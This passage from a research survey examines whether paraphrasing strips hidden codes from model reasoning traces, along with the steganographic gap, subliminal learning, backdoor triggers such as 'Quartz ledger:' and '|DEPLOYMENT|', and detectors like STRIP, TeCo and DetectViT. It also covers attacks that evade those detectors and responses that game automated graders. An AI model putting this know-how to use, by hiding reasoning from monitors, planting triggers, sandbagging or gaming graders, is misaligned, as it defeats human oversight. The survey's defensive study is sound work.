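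Roger also deleted words at random from the traces used to train one of the weaker models. Deleting 5% lowered the model's accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. If the original traces contained a fragile code, deletions should have lowered accuracy more for training on the originals than for training on the paraphrases, but there was no significant difference. He considered this evidence ambiguous because base models have trouble learning from badly damaged text whether or not it contains a code.

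Anthropic (2026) later applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the paraphraser. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, training on the paraphrased traces again didn't hurt performance. Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Mythos Preview with the same paraphraser and 9,000 math traces from a checkpoint after most of its reinforcement learning. The two trained models again had very similar scores.

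Anthropic concludes from the Mythos Preview test that whatever the paraphrases lost contributed little to performance. It then infers that most of the information the model uses in its mathematics traces is probably understandable to people. This inference assumes that the paraphraser would have removed a hidden signal.

### Signals that paraphrase leaves in place

Anwar and colleagues tested this assumption with signals they had planted. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to summarize loan applications and, separately, to predict from a summary whether the lender accepted the application. The dataset was artificial. The applicant's nationality determined the decision, and financial details alone predicted it only about 70% of the time. The summaries could not mention nationality, so the model learned to signal it in one of six ways. Two used formatting, two used wording, and two used the meaning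 of the text.

Before paraphrasing, the model read every signal correctly. The team then had the original Qwen model paraphrase 1,000 summaries of each kind using two instructions, a mild one adapted from Roger's and a strong one to disrupt anything that might carry a hidden signal. The table shows how often the trained reader still predicted the decision correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

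| Signal | Mild paraphrase | Strong paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting: headings | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting: lists | 96% | 74% |
| Wording: choice between two near-synonyms | 84% | 38% |
| Wording: active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning: skeptical or neutral treatment | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning: favourable or unfavourable reading of the facts | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser removed only one of the six signals and weakened another to 84%. Signals hidden in the meaning survived both paraphrasers almost untouched, because any paraphrase that preserves the meaning also preserves what is hidden in it.

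The reader's 38% accuracy is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of that signal survived the strong paraphraser. The paraphraser may often have swapped the two near-synonyms, which would make the reader choose the wrong answer. A reader who reversed every prediction would be right 62% of the time. In Roger's method, a model trained on such paraphrases could learn the reversed code and perform well. Roger had warned that a paraphraser might change the wording in a reversible way.

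Stronger paraphrasing also did more damage to the content. A language model compared 100 pairs of each kind and judged that the strong paraphraser had damaged relevant content in 12% to 24% of summaries, depending on the signal, compared with 0% to 6% for the mild one. One paraphrase changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount, and another changed 12 years to a decade and a half.

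The damage from paraphrasing changed decisions even on summaries with no hidden signal. When a model judged only from the visible content, its accuracy rose from 71% to 74% on applications that should be accepted, but fell from 67% to 59% on those that should be rejected. The paraphraser had made many of the unfavourable details vaguer.

As Anwar and colleagues argue, both results of Roger's method are ambiguous. Equal accuracy could mean that the traces held no code, that the code survived paraphrasing, or that the base model failed to learn the code from the training examples. Lower accuracy could mean that the paraphraser removed a code or that it damaged the reasoning.

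The experiment with loan summaries shows only that paraphrase can fail to remove hidden signals. The researchers taught the model its signals directly, and a code that emerged during ordinary training might be messier and easier to disrupt. Loan summaries also leave more room for signals in tone and emphasis than mathematical reasoning does. Anthropic's paraphrasers were different models and could have removed more of any signal. The results on Claude are still evidence against codes in formatting or wording that those paraphrasers would have broken, but they provide little evidence about signals in the meaning.

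### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose comparing two readers of the same text. The receiver is the model suspected of knowing the code. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know it. Each attempts a task with and without the text, and the improvement measures how much usable information the text gives that reader. The steganographic gap is the difference:

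gap = (receiver's gain from the text) − (sentinel's gain from the text)

Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalized version, which is the share of the receiver's benefit that the sentinel doesn't get.

In an invented example, the receiver and the sentinel each solve 50% of a set of problems when given no trace. With the original trace, the receiver solves 90% and the sentinel 60%. Their gains are 40 and 10 points, so the gap is 30 points and the normalized gap is 0.75. The table adds two possible effects of paraphrasing.

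| Trace | Receiver solves | Sentinel solves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | – |
| Original | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Paraphrase that removes the hidden signal | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Paraphrase that damages only the visible content | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

The receiver's accuracy falls in both paraphrased cases, so a tester who measured only that accuracy couldn't tell the cases apart. The gap closes only when the hidden signal disappears.

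A gap can appear even if the text is statistically perfect, because the gap is measured from the readers' behaviour. It also doesn't depend on the amount of hidden information. One hidden bit can produce a large gap if it settles a decision, while a long message irrelevant to the task produces none.

On the six planted signals, the receiver's accuracy exceeded the sentinel's by 27 to 52 percentage points. After strong paraphrasing, the gaps for the two signals carried by meaning were still 42 and 30 points, which correctly indicated that those signals had survived. For the two signals carried by wording, the gaps fell to −32 and −21 points. The receiver was still relying on a scrambled signal, while the sentinel judged from the finances.

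Anwar and colleagues also tested a code that anyone could read. They trained a smaller model to write summaries in a positive or negative tone depending on nationality. The sentinel and the receiver both predicted the decision with 88% accuracy, and there was no positive gap. By their definition, a signal that any capable reader can use isn't steganographic.

The measurement depends on both models performing as well as they can. For the signal in the headings, the sentinel scored only 48%, because the summaries looked unlike those it had trained on. When it rewrote each summary in its own style before deciding, it scored 65%, which cut the gap from 52 to about 35 points. A confused or less capable sentinel can therefore make it look as if there is a code when there isn't. The test can also miss a real code if the receiver deliberately does badly.

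The tester also has to choose a task that the hidden information affects. If a trace contains instructions for later, its reader may do nothing unusual during the test. Anwar and colleagues suggest running many tasks based on specific threats and comparing sentinels of different abilities. A sentinel may be hard to find for the most capable models, because it would need to be about as capable but unable to read the code, and a related model may share some of the same habits.

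### Subliminal learning

Text can also carry an unintentional signal. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of the teacher model that wrote its training data, even though the data is unrelated to the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which a teacher told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. Students trained on these sequences named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, even after the researchers had filtered out references to the trait.

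A model with a certain preference generated the numbers, and no search selected them for their effect on the student. The effect is known mainly from cases where teacher and student start as the same model, and results across different models are mixed.

Researchers disagree about how easily the signal breaks. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls it brittle, citing two studies. Gisler and colleagues report that one of these, by Schrodi and colleagues, found weaker transmission when the student's task prompt paraphrased the teacher's. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed to students in all eight new training tasks tested. These findings are compatible, because the signal may appear in many kinds of data and still depend on the student receiving that data in a familiar context.

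Paraphrasing the training data doesn't reliably prevent a student model from acquiring its teacher's preference. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested paraphrasing on worked solutions to mathematics problems, and students still acquired the preference in many combinations of model and trait.

Gisler and colleagues found that paraphrasing can even introduce the signal. They gave GPT-4.1 nano 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals and told it to love a particular animal while paraphrasing them faithfully. An automatic judge discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed telltale words. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model that had not been told to love the animal.

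The preference for dolphins was 19.1 percentage points higher in the student of the dolphin-loving teacher, and the same comparison for eagles gave 11.1 points. The effects for elephants and wolves were only 2 to 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. When the sentences insulted the teacher's favourite animal, the effect was about the same, at 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles.

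The filters may have missed small differences in meaning. A second automatic judge rejected about 2% of the accepted paraphrases of unrelated sentences, and no human checked whether the paraphrases were faithful. But softened insults seem unlikely to explain the effect, since the researchers found them in fewer than 0.5% of the samples they checked.

This experiment doesn't test whether a neutral paraphraser would remove an existing signal, because the teacher with the preference wrote the paraphrases. A direct test would have an unrelated model reword data that already transmits a preference, then measure the preference in students trained on the original and reworded data. Students trained on a neutral teacher's data, reworded the same way, would provide the baseline.

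The choice of paraphraser matters when paraphrase is used as a safeguard. A model with an unwanted trait could pass it on to a student trained on its paraphrases, even if they are faithful to the original data, especially if the student started as the same model.

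## Fragile natural inputs and sturdy optimized ones

A perturbation test can misclassify artifacts even when nobody is trying to beat it. Some natural artifacts lose their scores after a slight change, and some optimized ones keep theirs through changes that would affect almost any natural artifact.

### Photographs that a slight change corrects

Classifiers get some ordinary photographs wrong, and a tiny change to the photograph often corrects the answer. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, call these photographs natural adversarial images. They trained 40 networks on pictures of celebrities' faces, each to recognize one attribute, such as wavy hair or narrow eyes. For 1,000 of the training pictures, they then searched for imperceptible changes that would reverse a network's answer. The search reversed nearly 73% of the wrong answers but,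 their counts imply, only about 37% of the right ones.

After two passes through the training data, a faint change could correct 2,918 wrong answers. When training ended, 56% of those answers were still wrong and still correctable by a faint change. But Rozsa and colleagues chose each change to correct the answer, so their result shows that many errors lie near a decision boundary, not that random noise would correct them.

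*Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) used changes fixed in advance, such as mirroring the image or enlarging it by 5%. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's label probabilities before and after the change. On ImageNet, mirroring detected attacked images with an AUROC of 0.966 and natural errors with an AUROC of 0.823. The classifier's confidence alone, without any perturbation, detected natural errors with an AUROC of 0.806.

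Instability in these tests is therefore partly a sign that the label is wrong, whatever the cause. The attacked images were easier to detect than the natural errors, so the attack seems to add some fragility of its own. However, the comparison didn't match the two groups on confidence.

Natural errors are also common. The classifier's first choice was wrong for 19% of ImageNet pictures. At that rate, it would misclassify 1,900 of 10,000 ordinary uploads, and a test that flagged a quarter of those errors would raise 475 false alarms.

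Ambiguous pictures cause false alarms too. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) reports that its detector wrongly flagged 461 of 21,673 unaltered images, or 2.1%. One was a picture that the classifier could not clearly identify as a lemon or a jackfruit, and removing noise changed its label to lemon. The result also depends on which change is applied. In a false alarm examined in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (2022), flipping, shifting and rotating an unaltered picture made it look attacked, while adding noise gave slight evidence that it was unaltered.

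### Ordinary answers that depend on their layout

Automatic graders' scores can depend on layout even for answers that nobody optimized, as Wu and colleagues found with reward models. A correct answer can therefore lose points in a perturbation test only because the grader rewards boxes or headings.

A grader is sometimes right to lower a score when formatting is removed. Numbered steps make a repair guide easier to follow, and a table makes a list of doses easier to check. Suppose a good repair guide's grade falls by 0.9 when the guide is turned into one long paragraph, and by 0.3 when it is paraphrased. The Evaluator Stress Test of Akter and colleagues divides the first loss by the sum of the two, which gives 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. That is above the test's threshold of 0.6, so it would flag the guide as an attempt to game the grader.

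A stable grade can be just as misleading, because the grader may be insensitive to the kind of change made. *RubricRobustness* examined two widely used systems that grade answers against lists of criteria, one for medical questions and one for general questions. It damaged answers by reversing statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text. The graders reliably detected reversed statements but often gave answers with added irrelevant text the same score as before.

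### Code, proofs and passwords

Some artifacts are fragile because their value depends on every character. In a program, changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" can make a loop run once too often. A proof checker rejects a proof if one wrong symbol makes a step invalid, and a login page rejects a password with one wrong letter. If acceptance scores 1 and rejection scores 0, changing any one character of a password lowers its score as much as possible, even if its owner chose it by rolling dice.

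A threshold set on ordinary prose would flag nearly all such artifacts. For code and proofs, the tester can instead use changes that the format's rules allow. Renaming a variable throughout a program or reordering two independent functions leaves a correct program correct, and renaming the variables in a valid proof leaves it valid. The renaming test of Helff and colleagues uses this kind of change. A password allows no harmless changes, so perturbing its characters cannot show where it came from.

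Harmless changes don't expose every cheat. For example, a program that looks up memorized answers will still pass its visible tests after someone renames its variables.

### Triggers that work in any context

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small square or an odd phrase, to some training examples and changes their answers. The trained model behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger.

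*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. In the poisoned training examples, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with the user's suggestion. After training, putting the phrase before any question makes the model agree with the suggestion. A working backdoor of this kind succeeds on nearly all triggered prompts, while the model still answers about 88% of ordinary prompts correctly.

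The attacker can choose any phrase or square as the trigger, so training optimizes the model's response more than the trigger itself. Like expectation over transformation, this training rewards success across many variations, in this case different questions or pictures. The trigger's effect should therefore be unusually stable when the surrounding question or picture changes.

### STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) builds a detector on this stability. The detector blends the incoming picture with other pictures and checks how uncertain the classifier becomes. In one example, a backdoored classifier gave various labels to a handwritten 8 blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. When the 8 had a small square in its corner, the classifier labelled every blend as a 7, the attacker's chosen digit.

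STRIP makes N blends, usually 100, and computes

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

where yₙᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives label i for blend n. The inner sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of one prediction, which is zero when the classifier is certain. STRIP flags a picture when the average entropy H is unusually low.

This formula measures how certain the classifier is about each blend, not whether it gives the blends the same label. If the classifier gave every blend a different label with 99% confidence, H would still be low. The method works because the classifier is usually uncertain about a blend of two natural pictures but confident about a blend containing a strong trigger.

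The defender can set the threshold using only natural pictures. For one trigger on CIFAR-10, the entropy of these pictures averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the values follow a bell curve, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27. Gao and colleagues used 0.28.

The researchers tested five combinations of trigger and dataset, with 2,000 natural and 2,000 triggered pictures for each. At a 1% false positive rate, STRIP missed none of the triggered pictures in four combinations. In the fifth, handwritten digits with a square trigger, it missed 1.85%, although the paper says elsewhere that it always missed less than 1%. Making a trigger 90% transparent barely helped the attacker, as STRIP still missed only 0.1% of triggered pictures at a 0.5% false positive rate.

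Natural pictures can also be very stable under blending. In one of the transparency tests, the most stable natural picture had an entropy of 0.004, while the least stable triggered one had 0.017. A test that perfectly separates natural from triggered pictures in one experiment may therefore fail to do so in another.

STRIP also depends on the trigger working on pictures from every category. Gao and colleagues trained a backdoor that succeeded on 98.2% of pictures from seven of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending could then disrupt the context that the trigger needed. The entropies of triggered and natural pictures still differed, but a defender without examples of triggered pictures would have had trouble setting a useful threshold. They concluded that STRIP was not effective against this kind of backdoor.

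### Triggers that work on only one picture

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a network to make a different trigger for each picture. In a tenth of the training examples, they attached a trigger made for another picture and kept the correct label, so the classifier learned to respond to a trigger only on the picture it was made for. On CIFAR-10, matching triggers worked 99.3% of the time, but when the trigger was made for another picture, the classifier still gave the right label 88.2% of the time.

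Blending in another picture breaks the match that such a trigger needs. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how this affects STRIP and also tested their own detector, TeCo. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across their combinations of dataset and network.

| Trigger | STRIP | TeCo |
|---|---|---|
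| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 0.736–0.992 | 0.682–0.987 |
| Fixed picture blended over the whole image | 0.533–0.959 | 0.917–0.982 |
| Fixed low-frequency pattern | 0.912–0.995 | 0.834–0.993 |
| Different trigger for each picture | 0.249–0.944 | 0.811–0.990 |
| Nearly invisible change (WaNet) | 0.356–0.726 | 0.888–0.987 |

For Nguyen and Tran's triggers, STRIP's AUROC was between 0.249 and 0.430 in nine of ten combinations. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the classifier was usually less certain about the blended triggered pictures than about the blended natural ones. Nguyen and Tran report that their triggers still survived smoothing and reductions in colour depth, so a trigger that is fragile under blending can be sturdy under other changes.

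TeCo uses this unevenness to detect triggered pictures. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, at five strengths each. For each kind, it records the lowest strength that changes the label, or 6 if none does. The score is the standard deviation of these numbers. For example, with five kinds of corruption, a natural picture might give 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, for a score of 0.49, while a triggered picture might give 6, 6, 1, 6 and 1, for a score of 2.45. The test needs only the classifier's labels, and it doesn't depend on triggered pictures being more or less stable overall.

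A trigger in a text can show the same contrast. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model that repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Related phrases, such as "you are now deployed", do not cause this behaviour. The rest of the prompt can change freely, but changing the trigger may stop the behaviour. A tester who changes random words would therefore see the behaviour continue in some copies and might see it stop in others. For example, in a 14-word prompt with a two-word trigger, replacing three random words leaves the trigger intact in 60% of copies.

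### Later error rates

STRIP did worse in later experiments than in its original evaluation. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that STRIP caught 82% and 89% of triggered pictures on two models, even at a 10% false positive rate. The detection rate fell sharply for triggers that were blended patterns, physical objects or photo filters.

Attackers can also train the model to defeat the entropy score. Gao and colleagues added blends of triggered pictures with random labels to the training data, which made the entropies of natural and triggered pictures similar. This training also raised the natural pictures' entropy above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.3 for ten labels, which would make a defender suspicious of the model. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes a training penalty that keeps both entropy distributions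 close to the original one, so that neither the picture nor the model looks suspicious.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still described abnormal stability as a signature of triggers that work on any input, including in systems that locate objects in a scene. But in *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found high false positive rates when they ran three tests based on how labels respond to changes in the image on vision transformers, a widely used type of image model. Scale-Up multiplies the pixel values by several factors, and PatchProc alters the image patch by patch. Each cell gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate.

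| Test | BadViT attack | TrojViT attack | BadCLIP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 78% / 62% | 55% / 52% | 99% / 40% |
| Scale-Up | 89% / 31% | 85% / 42% | 92% / 65% |
| PatchProc | 91% / 18% | 88% / 21% | 87% / 27% |
| DetectViT | 100% / 1.6% | 91% / 5.9% | 100% / 0.2% |

A better threshold would not rescue TeCo against TrojViT, where its AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

DetectViT detects backdoor triggers without changing the picture, so it doesn't depend on fragility or stability. It examines the model's attention heads, the parallel components that select which areas of the picture to use. On natural pictures, different heads tend to use different areas. A patch trigger makes nearly all of them use the same area, while a faint trigger spread over the picture makes some heads much more narrowly focused than others. DetectViT flags a picture if either effect is more than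 three standard deviations above its average on 128 clean pictures.

### Universal perturbations

An adversarial pattern can also be sturdy without a backdoor in the model. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes single patterns, nearly invisible to people, that made a classifier mislabel most natural images. The patterns also worked well on other networks. The search scores each pattern on many images at once, so the pattern can't rely on the details of any one image.

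In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) studied how such a pattern interacts with a photograph. They fed a classifier the photograph, the pattern and their sum, and compared the raw outputs for all the labels. When they used a universal pattern made to produce the label "sea lion", the photograph acted like background noise. The outputs for the sum closely followed those for the pattern alone and had almost no correlation with those for the photograph.

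When the pattern was made for that photograph, the outputs for the sum followed those for the photograph more closely, even though the top label was wrong. Such a pattern produces the false label only when added to its own photograph, which helps explain why a small change to either can remove that label.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) also found, in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, that universal patterns aimed at a chosen label keep working when shifted across the picture, unlike standard patterns made for a single picture. These results suggest that a universal pattern would survive a change of picture better than an ordinary attack. STRIP might still not detect it, because blending also makes a faint pattern fainter and no one trained the classifier to respond to it.

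### Which way the anomaly points

Optimization can therefore raise or lower stability, depending on which changes to the input the search or training process included and whether it rewarded preserving the effect under those changes. An attack scored on one exact picture often produces a fragile result. Training a model to obey a trigger in any picture makes triggered inputs unusually stable, while training it to ignore the trigger in every picture but one can make them more fragile than natural inputs. If the training also rewards ordinary entropies, the test may find no difference between triggered and natural inputs.

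A tester who doesn't know what the optimizer rewarded could flag artifacts that are either unusually fragile or unusually stable. This covers more cases, but if each threshold flags 1% of natural artifacts, the combined false positive rate is 2%. Moving both thresholds outward can bring the rate back to 1%, but it lowers the detection rate on each side.

### What a flag means when cheating is rare

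Even a test with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if optimized artifacts are rare. If a share π of artifacts is optimized, r is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Akter and colleagues report a true positive rate of 78.6% and a false positive rate of 6.2%. About 17% of the responses in their data gamed the grader. At these rates, in a sample of 1,000 responses, the test would flag about 134 of the 170 gamed ones and about 51 of the 830 honest ones, so 72% of the flags would be right. That is close to the precision they report.

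If only 1% of 10,000 responses were gamed, the test would correctly flag 79 of the 100 gamed ones and wrongly flag 614 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 11% of the flags would be right, though the test is the same. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.8%.

These figures also depend on the quality of the perturbations. Akter and colleagues report results for rewrites that passed stricter checks of meaning, and the false positive rate when reformatted copies failed the checks. They give no true positive rate for failed checks, so the last row assumes that the true positive rate stays the same.

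| Checks of meaning | True positives | False positives | Flags right if 17% are gamed | Flags right if 1% are gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed at a stricter level | 71.3% | 3.1% | 83% | 19% |
| Passed at the usual level | 78.6% | 6.2% | 72% | 11% |
| Failed | 78.6% (assumed) | 18.3% | 47% | 4% |

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. With the usual error rates and 1% of responses gamed, 11% of the responses that one test flags would actually be gamed, compared with 62% of those flagged by both it and a second, independent test of the same quality. Running the same test again would help much less, because an honest repair guide that loses points when its numbered steps are removed will probably lose them again.

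Huang and colleagues put triggers in 5% of their test pictures. At that rate, based on results for the BadViT attack, about 21% of the pictures PatchProc flags would contain triggers, compared with 77% for DetectViT. If only 0.1% of pictures had triggers, DetectViT's share would fall to about 6%.

### Controls for a sound study

A study can report a high AUROC because its natural baseline was too easy. Four controls make it clearer what the test detects:

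- **Natural items with similar scores.** These keep regression to the mean from looking like an effect of optimization. The two summaries that Akter and colleagues use as examples are well matched in this respect.
- **Natural errors.** The baseline should include photographs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, and poor answers that a grader overrates by accident. *Feature-Filter* (2021) describes a related check, which adds three kinds of natural noise to pictures and tests whether the detector still accepts them. But it uses only noise that leaves the classifier's label unchanged, so it omits the cases most likely to cause false alarms.
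- **Failed optimization attempts.** On a small network, most of the triggered pictures that STRIP missed had lost their effect and no longer received the attacker's label. Missing them did little harm, but it shows that STRIP responds to a working trigger, not to the mere presence of one. Studies that include only successful attacks can't separate the two.
- **Perturbations checked for meaning.** For prose, people or models can compare the original with the changed copy. For code, the tester can run a full set of tests on a known correct program after each kind of change. The study should also include some changes that do damage the content, to confirm that the evaluator notices them.
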